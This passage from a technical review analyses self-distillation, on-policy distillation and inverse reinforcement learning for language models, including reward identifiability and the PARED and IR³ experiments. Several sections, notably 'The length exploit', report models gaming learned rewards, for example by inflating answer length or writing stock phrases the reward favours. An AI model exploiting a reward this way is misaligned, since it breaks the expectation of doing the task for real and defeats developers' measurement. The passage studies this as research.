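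Their study also casts doubt on SDFT's apparent advantage in preserving old abilities. Whoever wrote the text, the average score on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on the new task. SFT may therefore have caused more forgetting partly because the learning rate that gave it the best accuracy on the new task was bad for preserving old abilities.

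### Whether the implicit reward makes this inverse RL

Shenfeld and colleagues derive their implicit reward by imagining an update that maximizes some reward $r$ while a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its current policy $\pi_k$. The best next policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}.$$

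Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so they assume that the model behaves roughly like $\pi^*$ when it can see the demonstration. Dropping the constants leaves

$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x).$$

This splits into a reward for each token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the reward is $\log 3\approx1.10$. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.5, the reward is about −1.61. A gradient step that reduces the reverse KL between student and teacher is the same, in expectation, as a policy-gradient step on this reward.

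The algebra is correct, but it would work for any teacher. For any target distribution $q$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log q(y\mid x)]+H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is entropy, so $\log q$ can always serve as a reward. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, describe ordinary distillation from another model in just this way. SFT has an implicit reward for every token as well, as the *Beyond Imitation* paper proved. If having an implicit reward were enough to make a method inverse RL, SFT would also be inverse RL, and it would make no sense to ask why inverse RL beats SFT.

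SDFT also lacks the step that defines inverse RL, which is fitting a reward so that demonstrations score well. It never checks how the demonstration itself scores. The reward is defined only for prompts that come with a demonstration, so after training it can't be used to grade an answer to a new prompt.

Moreover, the best version of SDFT doesn't follow the derivation. The equivalence requires reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked better in practice. At a given prefix, the derivative of forward KL with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is

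$$\pi_\theta(v)-\pi_T(v),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is the SFT derivative with the teacher's probabilities in place of the expert's single token. The method is then essentially DAgger with a prompted copy of the model as the expert. *iSDFT* (2026) similarly describes the target at each student-written prefix as the teacher's own distribution.

The difference matters most for tokens that the student would hardly ever write. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.01. Forward KL raises that token's logit with a gradient of 0.89, while reverse KL's gradient is only about 0.07 because it weights each token by the student's own probability. A method that only scored sampled answers would have even more trouble, since the student would first have to write the right token by chance. This probably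 helps explain how SDFT could teach facts that the model had never seen.

The gradient is also simpler than the one needed to maximize the reward of a whole answer, because it treats the student's prefix as given and ignores how an early token affects later ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tried an unbiased alternative that accounts for that effect and found no measurable benefit.

SDFT is therefore better described as on-policy training with labels than as inverse RL. It shows that a developer can train a model on its own text without fitting a reward to demonstrations. But the labels carry information about the expert, so SDFT doesn't show that training on this text helps without informative guidance.

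### What the implicit reward measures

Even if SDFT isn't inverse RL, its log-ratio could still be a good measure of quality. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, analyzed the same ratio for a teacher that sees feedback $z$, such as a correct answer or test results. They assume that the model's predictions with and without $z$ come from one consistent joint distribution. The token rewards then add up to

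$$\log\frac{P(z\mid x,y)}{P(z\mid x)},$$

which is how much more predictable the feedback becomes once one has read the answer. If the answer makes the feedback twice as likely, the reward is $\log2\approx0.69$.

An answer can raise this number without being good. In one of Shen and colleagues' coding examples, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. They reduced this effect by subtracting part of the score that the teacher would give the same tokens in response to a different problem.

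SDFT has a similar flaw. Its students sometimes begin responses with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", even though their prompts contain no text or example. The teacher is more likely to produce these phrases because its prompt does contain one. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed them by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they call a heuristic fix.

*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) gives a condition under which the log-ratio does act as a true reward signal. For every action $a$ that the student might take in state $s$, it requires

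$$\log\pi_T(a\mid s,c)-\log\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\beta_T}A(s,a)-\log Z(s).$$

Here $A$ is how much the action improves the student's expected reward if the student itself continues, $\beta_T$ is a positive constant, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't necessarily satisfy this equation. It may favor a shortcut that the student can't complete without the solution, and then the log-ratio is positive for an action that lowers the student's chance of success.

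### Bad guidance on the student's own text

Training on the student's own text can fail completely in distillation from a separate teacher. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Afterward, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers rarely reached the limit and were never severely repetitive.

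The cause was visible before training. The untrained student's answers that ranked highest by the teacher's log-ratio were unusually long and repetitive, and hardly any were correct. On-policy training amplifies the student's mistakes in extreme cases like this one, and here it made such answers common. When Cui and colleagues excluded answers that reached the length limit, the average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%.

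*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely mechanism. Once a student had fallen into a loop, the teacher also assigned high probability to the next repetition, so the log-ratio barely penalized the repetition. DAgger's assumption that the expert's labels are right also fails here.

The teacher's guidance can also become less useful while remaining correct. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, found that late in a student's answer, the teacher still disagreed with the student on average but no longer distinguished sharply between the tokens the student might choose. They trained on each answer only up to the point where this contrast dropped. The average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student on five benchmarks rose from 36.8% to 40.1%, and stopping at random points helped less.

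A stronger teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same student with each of four teachers. With the most capable teacher, the student stayed near 2% on a set of competition problems. To find out why, they subtracted the average log-ratio on incorrect answers from the average on correct ones. The difference was negative for this teacher, so its guidance favored incorrect answers. For the teacher that gave the best final results, the difference started negative but later became positive.

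Narrowing is a different kind of failure, in which the model's answers become less varied. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, call it the dominant failure of self-distillation in mathematics. Giving models many attempts at each problem can reveal it. Cui and colleagues did this with two successful teachers and found that the trained students' lead over the original student shrank as the number of attempts grew. After extra sampling and a manual check, they found no problem that only a trained student could solve. In these cases, distillation had made the student more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

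SDFT did better on this test, and its lead over both the original model and SFT persisted up to 128 attempts. The demonstrations may have supplied something the model didn't already have, and the choice of loss may also have helped. In arithmetic experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, students trained with forward KL gained more from repeated attempts than those trained with reverse KL, even when both were equally accurate on a single attempt.

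But self-distillation isn't always stable. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on a series of tasks with SDPO and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives each whole answer one score. Both methods are on-policy, but the models trained with SDPO forgot more and sometimes collapsed. They conclude that on-policy data alone is not enough for learning a series of tasks.

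### Constant and random rewards

Using a reward that carries little or no information about quality is a more direct test of whether the reward matters. In control tasks, the best-known example is *SQIL* by Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019). It gives a reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the learner takes, without fitting a reward model. SQIL beat behavioral cloning and was competitive with GAIL on a range of simulated tasks and video games.

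The constant reward can't rank the learner's own attempts, since all of them earn 0, but it does mark which steps came from the expert. The learner estimates the total future reward of each action, so an action that leads back to states the expert visited gets a high value even though it earns nothing itself. SQIL shows that inverse RL's gains in control don't require a reward that identifies good behavior. The result may not carry over fully to text, where a model that has left the demonstrated prefixes can't return to them and can only reach prefixes that the network treats as similar.

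*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) went further and trained language models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 when the rewards reflected correct answers. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because the average update is zero when the reward is independent of the answer, by the same cancellation that makes linear SPIN equivalent to SFT.

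Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's limit on how far each update may move the model. The limit prevents the cancellation and favors whatever the model already tends to do. One of this model's tendencies was to reason in program code, which happened to work well on mathematics.

Robert and Qader summarize evidence that random training signals can raise scores on Qwen models but not on Llama or OLMo models, and that the improvement comes from abilities acquired in pretraining. A gain on a Qwen model may therefore not come from the demonstrations, and the Qwen result doesn't show that on-policy training works in general without a meaningful reward.

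Most of the SDFT experiments used Qwen models, but the choice of model can't explain all of the gains. The model had no prior knowledge of the 2025 disasters for training to bring out, and its score depended heavily on what the teacher could see. SDFT also improved a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions, using demonstrations that contained no reasoning. SFT on the same demonstrations lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its answers. This comparison shows the value of a teacher that supports the model's own reasoning, but without an offline run using the same teacher, we can't tell how much the rollouts contributed. Robert and Qader recommend giving the teacher random or empty information as a control. On the skill tasks, this would show how much of the gain depends on the demonstrations, but Shenfeld and colleagues report no such run there.

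## What counts as a recovered reward, and how fixed rewards perform

A reward recovered from demonstrations should be able to grade answers to prompts that have no demonstration. It should also keep working after training ends, when nobody is adjusting it to the model's latest mistakes. The log-ratio in self-distillation can train a model, but it can't grade an answer without a demonstration for that prompt.

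To make this exact, fit a reward $\hat r$ to demonstrations, freeze it, and test it on new prompts. Let $q$ be the source of the outputs to be ranked, such as a particular model. Draw pairs of outputs from $q$ for the same prompt $x$, and let $y$ be the one with the higher true reward $r$. The accuracy of $\hat r$ on $q$ is

$$\Pr\big[\hat r(x,y)>\hat r(x,y')\;\big|\;r(x,y)>r(x,y')\big],$$

with a tie counting as half. The reward is recovered for $q$ if its accuracy is well above one half. Nobody knows $r$, so in practice a checker, a person or another model has to decide which output is better.

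Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward can't gain accuracy by tracking which prompts are easier. The correlations for IQLearn's reward pooled outputs from different prompts, so they are only partial evidence of recovery. Accuracy also depends on $q$, so a reward can be accurate for one source of text and useless for another.

### Why demonstrations don't determine the reward

The definition doesn't require $\hat r$ to equal $r$, because no number of demonstrations could establish that. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward for which the demonstrator's behavior is optimal. For text, a reward is feasible if

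$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{expert}}}[r(x,y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. A constant reward always qualifies, since it makes every policy optimal. The other feasible rewards give the same top score to all the answers the expert might write, but they can rank the remaining answers in any order. If an expert writes only correct proofs, one feasible reward can rank a proof with a small slip above gibberish, and another can rank it below. A model that still makes mistakes needs a reward that shows which of its flawed answers is better, and the demonstrations don't determine that ranking.

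Even the reward for behavior that the expert does show is ambiguous. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can replace a reward with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for any function $\Phi$ of the state without changing the best policy. They call this potential-based shaping. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, it is the only change that is safe in every environment.

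Suppose a three-token answer earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with $\gamma=1$. If $\Phi$ is 0 at the prompt, 5 after the first token, −3 after the second and 0 at the end, the shaped rewards are 5, −8 and 4. The total is still 1, but the second token now looks like a serious mistake. In text generation, as long as $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every answer, shaping changes the totals of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. It therefore can't change how complete answers rank, but it makes the reward of any single token arbitrary.

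Inverse RL usually chooses one reward by assuming that the expert writes each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, the maximum-entropy assumption. It follows that

$$r(x,y)=\log p_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

This ranks every answer, but it equates quality with frequency. If the expert makes a certain slip in 1% of answers and uses a correct but unusual phrasing in 0.1%, the slip's reward is higher by $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

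A recovered reward can perform worse than a constant one when the demonstrators are imperfect. Kim and colleagues used up to five demonstrators, each of which knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made errors with the other four. They then tested how often a reward built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. Maximum-entropy inverse RL averaged 32.3%, compared with 50% for a constant reward. Their own method averaged 70.2%, but it also uses an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, which developers may not have.

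### The discriminator at the end of training

A more basic problem with GAIL's discriminator is that even an ideal one measures only how much likelier an answer is to come from the expert than from the current model. If the expert writes an answer twice as often as the model does, $D$ is 2/3. Once the model matches the expert, $D$ is 1/2 for every answer, so the reward $\log D$ is always about −0.69 and cannot rank them. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Real training stops short of a perfect match, so the discriminator still gives different answers different scores. But those scores measure how the expert differs from the latest model, so they vary less as the imitation improves.

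Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, builds the policy's probability into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

At the optimum, $D$ is again 1/2, but this now requires $f(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{expert}}(a\mid s)$. If the expert chooses one token with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, $f$ is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second, so the learned function still scores the first token higher.

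This $f$ rewards copying the expert, which may be the wrong behavior if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $h$ absorbs the shaping and $g$ is meant to be the reward. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In control tasks, AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed.

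The guarantee doesn't carry over to text because it requires an environment where functions of the current and next states can be separated given only their sum. In text, each prefix has only one possible predecessor, so for any $g$ one can choose $h$ token by token to give $f$ the right value. Setting $h$ to zero at the end of every answer removes some of this freedom, but with $\gamma=1$ the total of $g$ is then the expert's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. AIRL would thus recover the same reward as the maximum-entropy assumption and conflate frequency with quality in the same way.

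### Training signal, ranking and transfer

How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on what the reward is for, which is also the approach of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). For language models it helps to distinguish three grades of success:

- **Training signal:** a model improves when it trains against the reward. Developers may keep refitting the reward as the model changes.
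- **Ranking:** the frozen reward picks out the better of several new outputs. This is the definition given above.
- **Transfer:** the frozen reward trains a model that had not already learned from the demonstrations.

Improvement from training with a learned reward is weak evidence that the reward was recovered, since training can help for other reasons, such as preventing overfitting. Transfer is the hardest test because it uses reinforcement learning, which searches for outputs that the reward scores highly. Thousands of training steps may expose the reward's worst errors, which picking the best of 16 ordinary answers rarely does.

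Good ranking doesn't guarantee good training, either. *GRACE* (2025) describes a method that recovers rewards as program code. In BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions, these rewards reached 100% accuracy on every task. Yet agents trained on them sometimes failed to learn the right behavior, because the rewards gave poor guidance along the way.

### A classifier that recognizes the author

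A discriminator could identify human writing perfectly from its punctuation without measuring quality at all. If the human answer is better than the model's in 90% of pairs, this discriminator picks the better answer in 90% of them. When both answers come from the model, its accuracy is 50%. By the definition, it has recovered a reward for mixed pairs but not for the model's own outputs. Training and selection both apply the reward to the model's outputs, so only accuracy on pairs of those outputs matters, and high accuracy at telling demonstrations from samples is not evidence of recovery.

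The classifier could still work as a training signal for a while, because the model would learn human punctuation from it. Similarly, a model trained with Damani and colleagues' discriminator for bug fixes learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, tried to remove this shortcut by changing the positive examples. GPT-4 wrote their demonstrations, and they fitted rewards to three combinations:

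| Positive examples | Negative examples | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Starting model's answers | Quality and GPT-4's habits |
| Demonstrations | SFT model's answers | Mostly GPT-4's habits |
| SFT model's answers | Starting model's answers | What fine-tuning changed |

The last combination replaces the demonstrations with answers from a model trained on them through SFT. Its classifier still identifies the source of an answer, but both sources are now versions of the same model, and they differ only in that one was trained on the demonstrations. The reward therefore can't reflect anything in the demonstrations that the model didn't learn during SFT.

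Sun and van der Schaar then froze each reward and used it to choose among several answers from the SFT model, with no further training. They tested harmlessness with GPT-2 and helpfulness with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Separate, publicly available reward models gave the highest scores to answers chosen using the reward fitted to the two models' answers. These scores matched or beat those for answers chosen using a reward fitted to human preferences.

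GPT-4 also compared the chosen answers with the SFT model's ordinary ones. The chosen answers won 67.7% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 17.6%, and won 93.2% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 2.9%. Against answers chosen by the preference-based reward, those chosen by the demonstration-based reward won on harmlessness (42.2% to 22.7%) and lost narrowly on helpfulness (31.8% to 38.3%).

This is good evidence for ranking, and the gain can't come from policy training because none took place. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so part of the advantage may reflect its bias toward its own style. The other reward models gave similar results, so style is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

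*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addressed the shortcut by including the model's writing in both the positive and the negative examples. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any model solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted, so neither authorship nor style can fully separate the two sets.

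Using the reward fitted during training to choose among 16 solutions to each new problem beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings across mathematics, science and medicine. The largest gain was 17.4 points on school mathematics, but it raised a badly trained model from 38.4% to 55.7%, still below SFT's 70.1%. On the same problems, the best version of that model rose from 85.8% to 88.8%.

In all 18 combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tried, the reward also improved the choice among SFT answers from a Qwen model that was not used to fit it. One reward, fitted with a Llama model on medical questions, raised accuracy on school mathematics by 12.1 points, the same gain as one fitted on the mathematics itself. The reward may therefore detect something general, such as confused or unfinished reasoning, more than mathematical errors.

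They also changed a number or an operator in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the Llama model, the sharpest drop came within one token of the change in 65.8% of cases, 53.7 points above chance. But the training data included inserted errors, which probably made the test easier.

These rewards depend on more than a contrast between expert and model. Matching final answers in effect labels the model's solutions as correct or incorrect for the classifier, so the method resembles training with an answer key. The method would be hard to apply to essays or advice, where two good answers rarely end in the same few words.

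### Token rewards from a fine-tuned model

A developer may not need to fit a separate reward at all. Li and colleagues, whose *Beyond Imitation* paper proved that SFT is a special case of IQLearn, also used the result to improve SFT models. With no discounting, IQLearn's formulas for the policy, the reward and the value $v$ of a state combine to give

$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+v(s')-v(s),$$

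so the SFT model's log-probability is a shaped version of $r$. But SFT doesn't determine $v$, and each choice of $v$ gives a different $r$. The identity therefore doesn't show that $r$ is the reward that the expert had in mind. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where $\mu$ measures how strongly a penalty on the reward curves. The equivalence with SFT assumes no such penalty, so the bound doesn't apply to the reward they read from SFT.

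Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model that maximizes their sum can gain by stopping early. Li and colleagues instead use the reward

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in the second half earns $\log1.5\approx0.41$. In one example, they changed an overtime calculation so that it multiplied by 2.2 when it should have used 1.2, and the wrong digit got a low reward.

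Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, freezes both copies, samples answers from the current model, and makes each token likelier or less likely according to the total reward from that token onward. They ran it on four pretrained models, with the same 100,000 demonstrations for SFT and the same prompts for reinforcement learning. These are win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge:

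| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 60.6% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| Whole reward given at the end | 57.9% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 65.6% |
| Values $v$ left in the reward | 58.8% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| No halfway baseline | 49.8% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 50.6% |
| SPIN | 55.2% | 55.5% | 58.3% | 58.6% |

On MT-Bench, the method scored 0.22 to 0.46 points above SFT on a ten-point scale. Discounting later rewards made the results worse, and a baseline from about midway through SFT worked best.

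Some of the ablations probably perform worse because their updates are noisier, rather than because the reward is worse. Giving the whole reward at the end has the same expected gradient as giving it token by token, because rewards already earned can't depend on the next token. In theory, leaving the values in doesn't change the expected gradient either.

Removing the baseline, by contrast, changes the objective. Models trained on their own outputs with the raw log-probability as the reward performed about as well as SFT models or worse, so rollouts did not help without a suitable reward.

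The demonstrations had already shaped both frozen copies, so the reward contains no information about the expert that SFT hadn't already captured. The improvement must come from applying that information to the model's own outputs. This favors the on-policy explanation over the idea that inverse RL extracts information from the demonstrations that SFT misses.

What the reward asks of the model is easiest to see with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the model near the SFT policy. The best policy is then

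$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the second half of SFT raised the probability of one of two possible answers from 40% to 60%, this policy with $\beta=1$ raises it to 77%. The reward pushes the model further in the direction SFT was moving it. Sun and van der Schaar's best reward has nearly the same form, since an ideal classifier that distinguishes the SFT model's outputs from the starting model's would compute the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

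One could also continue in that direction without rollouts, by combining the two copies' probabilities each time the model generates a token. Li and colleagues report no such run, so their results don't show that on-policy training was necessary for the gain. The results do show that the frozen reward works as a training signal, but Li and colleagues don't test how well it ranks new answers or whether it can train a model that hasn't been through SFT.

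### Training a new model on a frozen reward

The closest test of transfer comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, who started from a reward they knew:

1. They trained an SFT version of Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning against an existing reward model. The result served as the expert.
2. For each prompt, they took one answer from the expert and four from the starting model, and trained a separate network to pick out the expert's.
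3. They froze that network and used it as the only reward to train a fresh copy of the starting model.

Across five existing reward models, the recovered reward ordered pairs of answers the same way as the known one in 84% to 88% of cases. Beigi and colleagues also compared ways of reproducing the expert:

| | Known reward | Win rate against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
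| SFT on the expert's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, with the expert's answers preferred | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The recovered reward closed 94% of the gap in known reward between the starting model and the expert, compared with 68% for SFT. However, the SFT baseline may have been weak, because its measured divergence from the expert was 0.0442, barely below the starting model's 0.0458.

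So a frozen reward recovered from one model's behavior can train another copy that has never seen the expert's answers, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The expert had been optimized for a reward while staying near the starting model, as the theory assumes, which is not true of human writers. The new model's answers had also served as the negative examples, so the reward was fitted to the same mistakes that training had to correct. Neither Beigi and colleagues nor Fanconi and colleagues report training a model from a different family on a frozen reward. In these studies, a reward recovered from human demonstrations has yet to pass even the easier test of training a new copy of the same model.

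DPO did slightly better than the recovered reward, though it has no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. Both methods learned from the contrast between the expert's answers and the starting model's, while SFT used only the expert's. In this experiment, that contrast was apparently enough to produce the gain.

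## Rewards that are refitted while the model trains

Most inverse RL methods keep refitting the reward as the model trains. Li and colleagues gave an early algorithm of this kind for language models in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. In each round, the developer samples answers from the current model, takes several gradient steps that raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower that of the samples, and then updates the model to suit the new reward. With only one round, this is the same as training on a frozen reward, because the developer fits the reward once, against the starting model's answers.

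Li and colleagues also ran a small test on a preference dataset, training only on the preferred answers. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected answers, while the inverse RL models gave higher probability to the preferred ones. One of the inverse RL models had no separate reward model, so the improvement didn't depend on having one.

A reward may have to keep changing because it is wrong about outputs it wasn't fitted on, or because, like GAIL's discriminator, it only measures how the expert differs from the current model. Refitting therefore doesn't rule out recovery. A reward counts as recovered if it ranks outputs well when held fixed, which researchers can test on any snapshot of a refitted reward. They can also freeze the reward at the start of training and see how much worse the model turns out.

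### A reward built from eight features

The fullest comparison of frozen and refitted rewards uses PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), the method behind the results of Wiliński and colleagues given at the start. Its discriminator never sees the text of an answer, only eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model assigns
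- the shares of five topics, which a statistical method finds from the words used
- the length in tokens

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 terms in all. The demonstrations are answers by GPT-5.1 to 2,000 prompts, with one version for adults and one for children. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single model serves both. After an initial fit against the starting model's answers, each training step goes as follows:

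1. Sample four answers per prompt from the current model and compute their features.
2. Add these features, with those of the matching demonstrations, to a buffer that covers the last 30 steps.
3. Refit the discriminator, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the buffer.
4. Score each answer with $\log D$ and update the model with GRPO, with a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

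This is a form of moment matching. Let $u$ be the vector of 44 terms and $D=\sigma(w\cdot u+b)$. At $w=0$ and $b=0$, where $D$ is ½ for every answer, the gradient of the discriminator's objective with respect to $w$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[u]\big).$$

If the two averages are equal, the best discriminator gives every answer the same score. Otherwise, its weights reflect whichever averages currently differ. If the model's answers become too long, the next refit can penalize length, even if the previous discriminator rewarded it.

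### The same rollouts with two different rewards

The control mentioned at the start, in which the reward is the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, allows a direct test of how much the reward matters. It keeps PARED's on-policy training, optimizer and number of steps, and removes only the fitting to demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues ran it on two models and from two starting points. A Gemini model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. These are the win rates, excluding ties:

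| | Qwen2.5, 3B | Gemma 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Raw scores, from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, from the original model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| DPO, after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Raw scores, after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED, after SFT | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen after SFT, using the learned reward gives a result 12 points higher than using the raw scores. This may be because the learned reward has separate weights for each audience. The raw average is computed the same way for adults and children, but the judge's instructions depended on the audience.

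The other comparisons are less favorable to the fitted reward. Starting from the original Qwen model, the two rewards performed equally well, and on Gemma the raw scores did better by 14 to 17 points. SFT on the demonstrations hadn't improved Gemma's answers, as rated by the judge, so rewarding Gemma for resembling them may not have helped much either. Training also brought Gemma's answers only slightly closer to the demonstrations. The distance between their features fell by 10% when training started from the original model, compared with 69% for Qwen. So the choice of reward clearly matters when the rollouts are the same, but a reward fitted to demonstrations isn't always better.

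PARED raised Qwen's score by 6.8 points over SFT. DPO, which learned from fixed pairs of a demonstration and an earlier model answer, raised it by 3.0. As in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, contrasting demonstrations with model answers therefore produces part of the gain without on-policy training.

PARED also helped with only 500 demonstrations. On Qwen, SFT reached 57.9%, while PARED reached 64.6% from the original model and 65.5% after SFT. PARED also beat SFT on a second set of prompts, with 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. SFT reached 56.1%, while PARED reached 71.7% from the original model and 66.6% after SFT. The original model was the worse starting point in the main experiment, so neither starting point was better in every experiment. The margins of error in these comparisons don't include differences between training runs.

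### The length exploit

To find out whether refitting was necessary, Wiliński and colleagues repeated the Qwen runs with the discriminator frozen after its initial fit. The model still trained on its own latest answers. They did this with all eight features and again without length:

| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, from the original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight features, after SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
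| Without length, from the original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, after SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Training with a frozen reward made the SFT model about 21 points worse (second row), but nearly all of that drop came from one feature (fourth row). The second row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a reward must keep changing.

The frozen discriminator had positive weights on length, so the model could raise the log-odds that an answer was a demonstration just by writing more. If $\ell$ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048, the adult version added $2.57\,\ell+2.75\,\ell^2$ to those log-odds. During training, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. Ignoring the products of length with other features, that growth adds about 2.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than ten.

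By the end of training, the frozen discriminator's ranking had reversed, and it scored the model's answers above the demonstrations about 92% of the time. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random demonstration above a random model answer, had fallen to 0.076. In the refitted run, the average answer grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, because longer answers stopped getting higher rewards once they no longer resembled demonstrations. When the judge compared the two models, the one trained with the refitted discriminator won 84.2% of decided comparisons.

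The exploit appeared only after SFT. The SFT model's answers were so similar to the demonstrations that the discriminator's AUC started at about 0.52, barely above chance. They were also slightly longer than the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens, so there was little reason to reward extra length. The frozen weights were probably fitted to small and partly accidental differences. The original model's answers were much easier to distinguish, with an AUC of 0.83, and the reward frozen at that point caused no comparable growth in length.

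With length removed from the features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one from both starting points. A single fixed function of the seven remaining features was enough to train the model, so for these features the reward had largely been recovered. The frozen reward also passed a limited version of the transfer test. Starting from the original model, which had never trained on the demonstrations, it reached 83.2%, compared with 79.0% for SFT. The judge scored the runs with and without length in separate batches, so comparisons between them are rough, but removing length seems to have helped the original model more than refitting the reward did.

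In the refitted run after SFT, the win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8% even though the discriminator's AUC stayed close to chance, at 0.52 in the first measurement and 0.54 in the last. This is puzzling, because a discriminator that can hardly separate the demonstrations from the model's answers shouldn't provide much useful training signal. GRPO may partly explain the gain. It usually rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, so small differences in score still produce large updates.

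### Choosing among answers with the fitted reward

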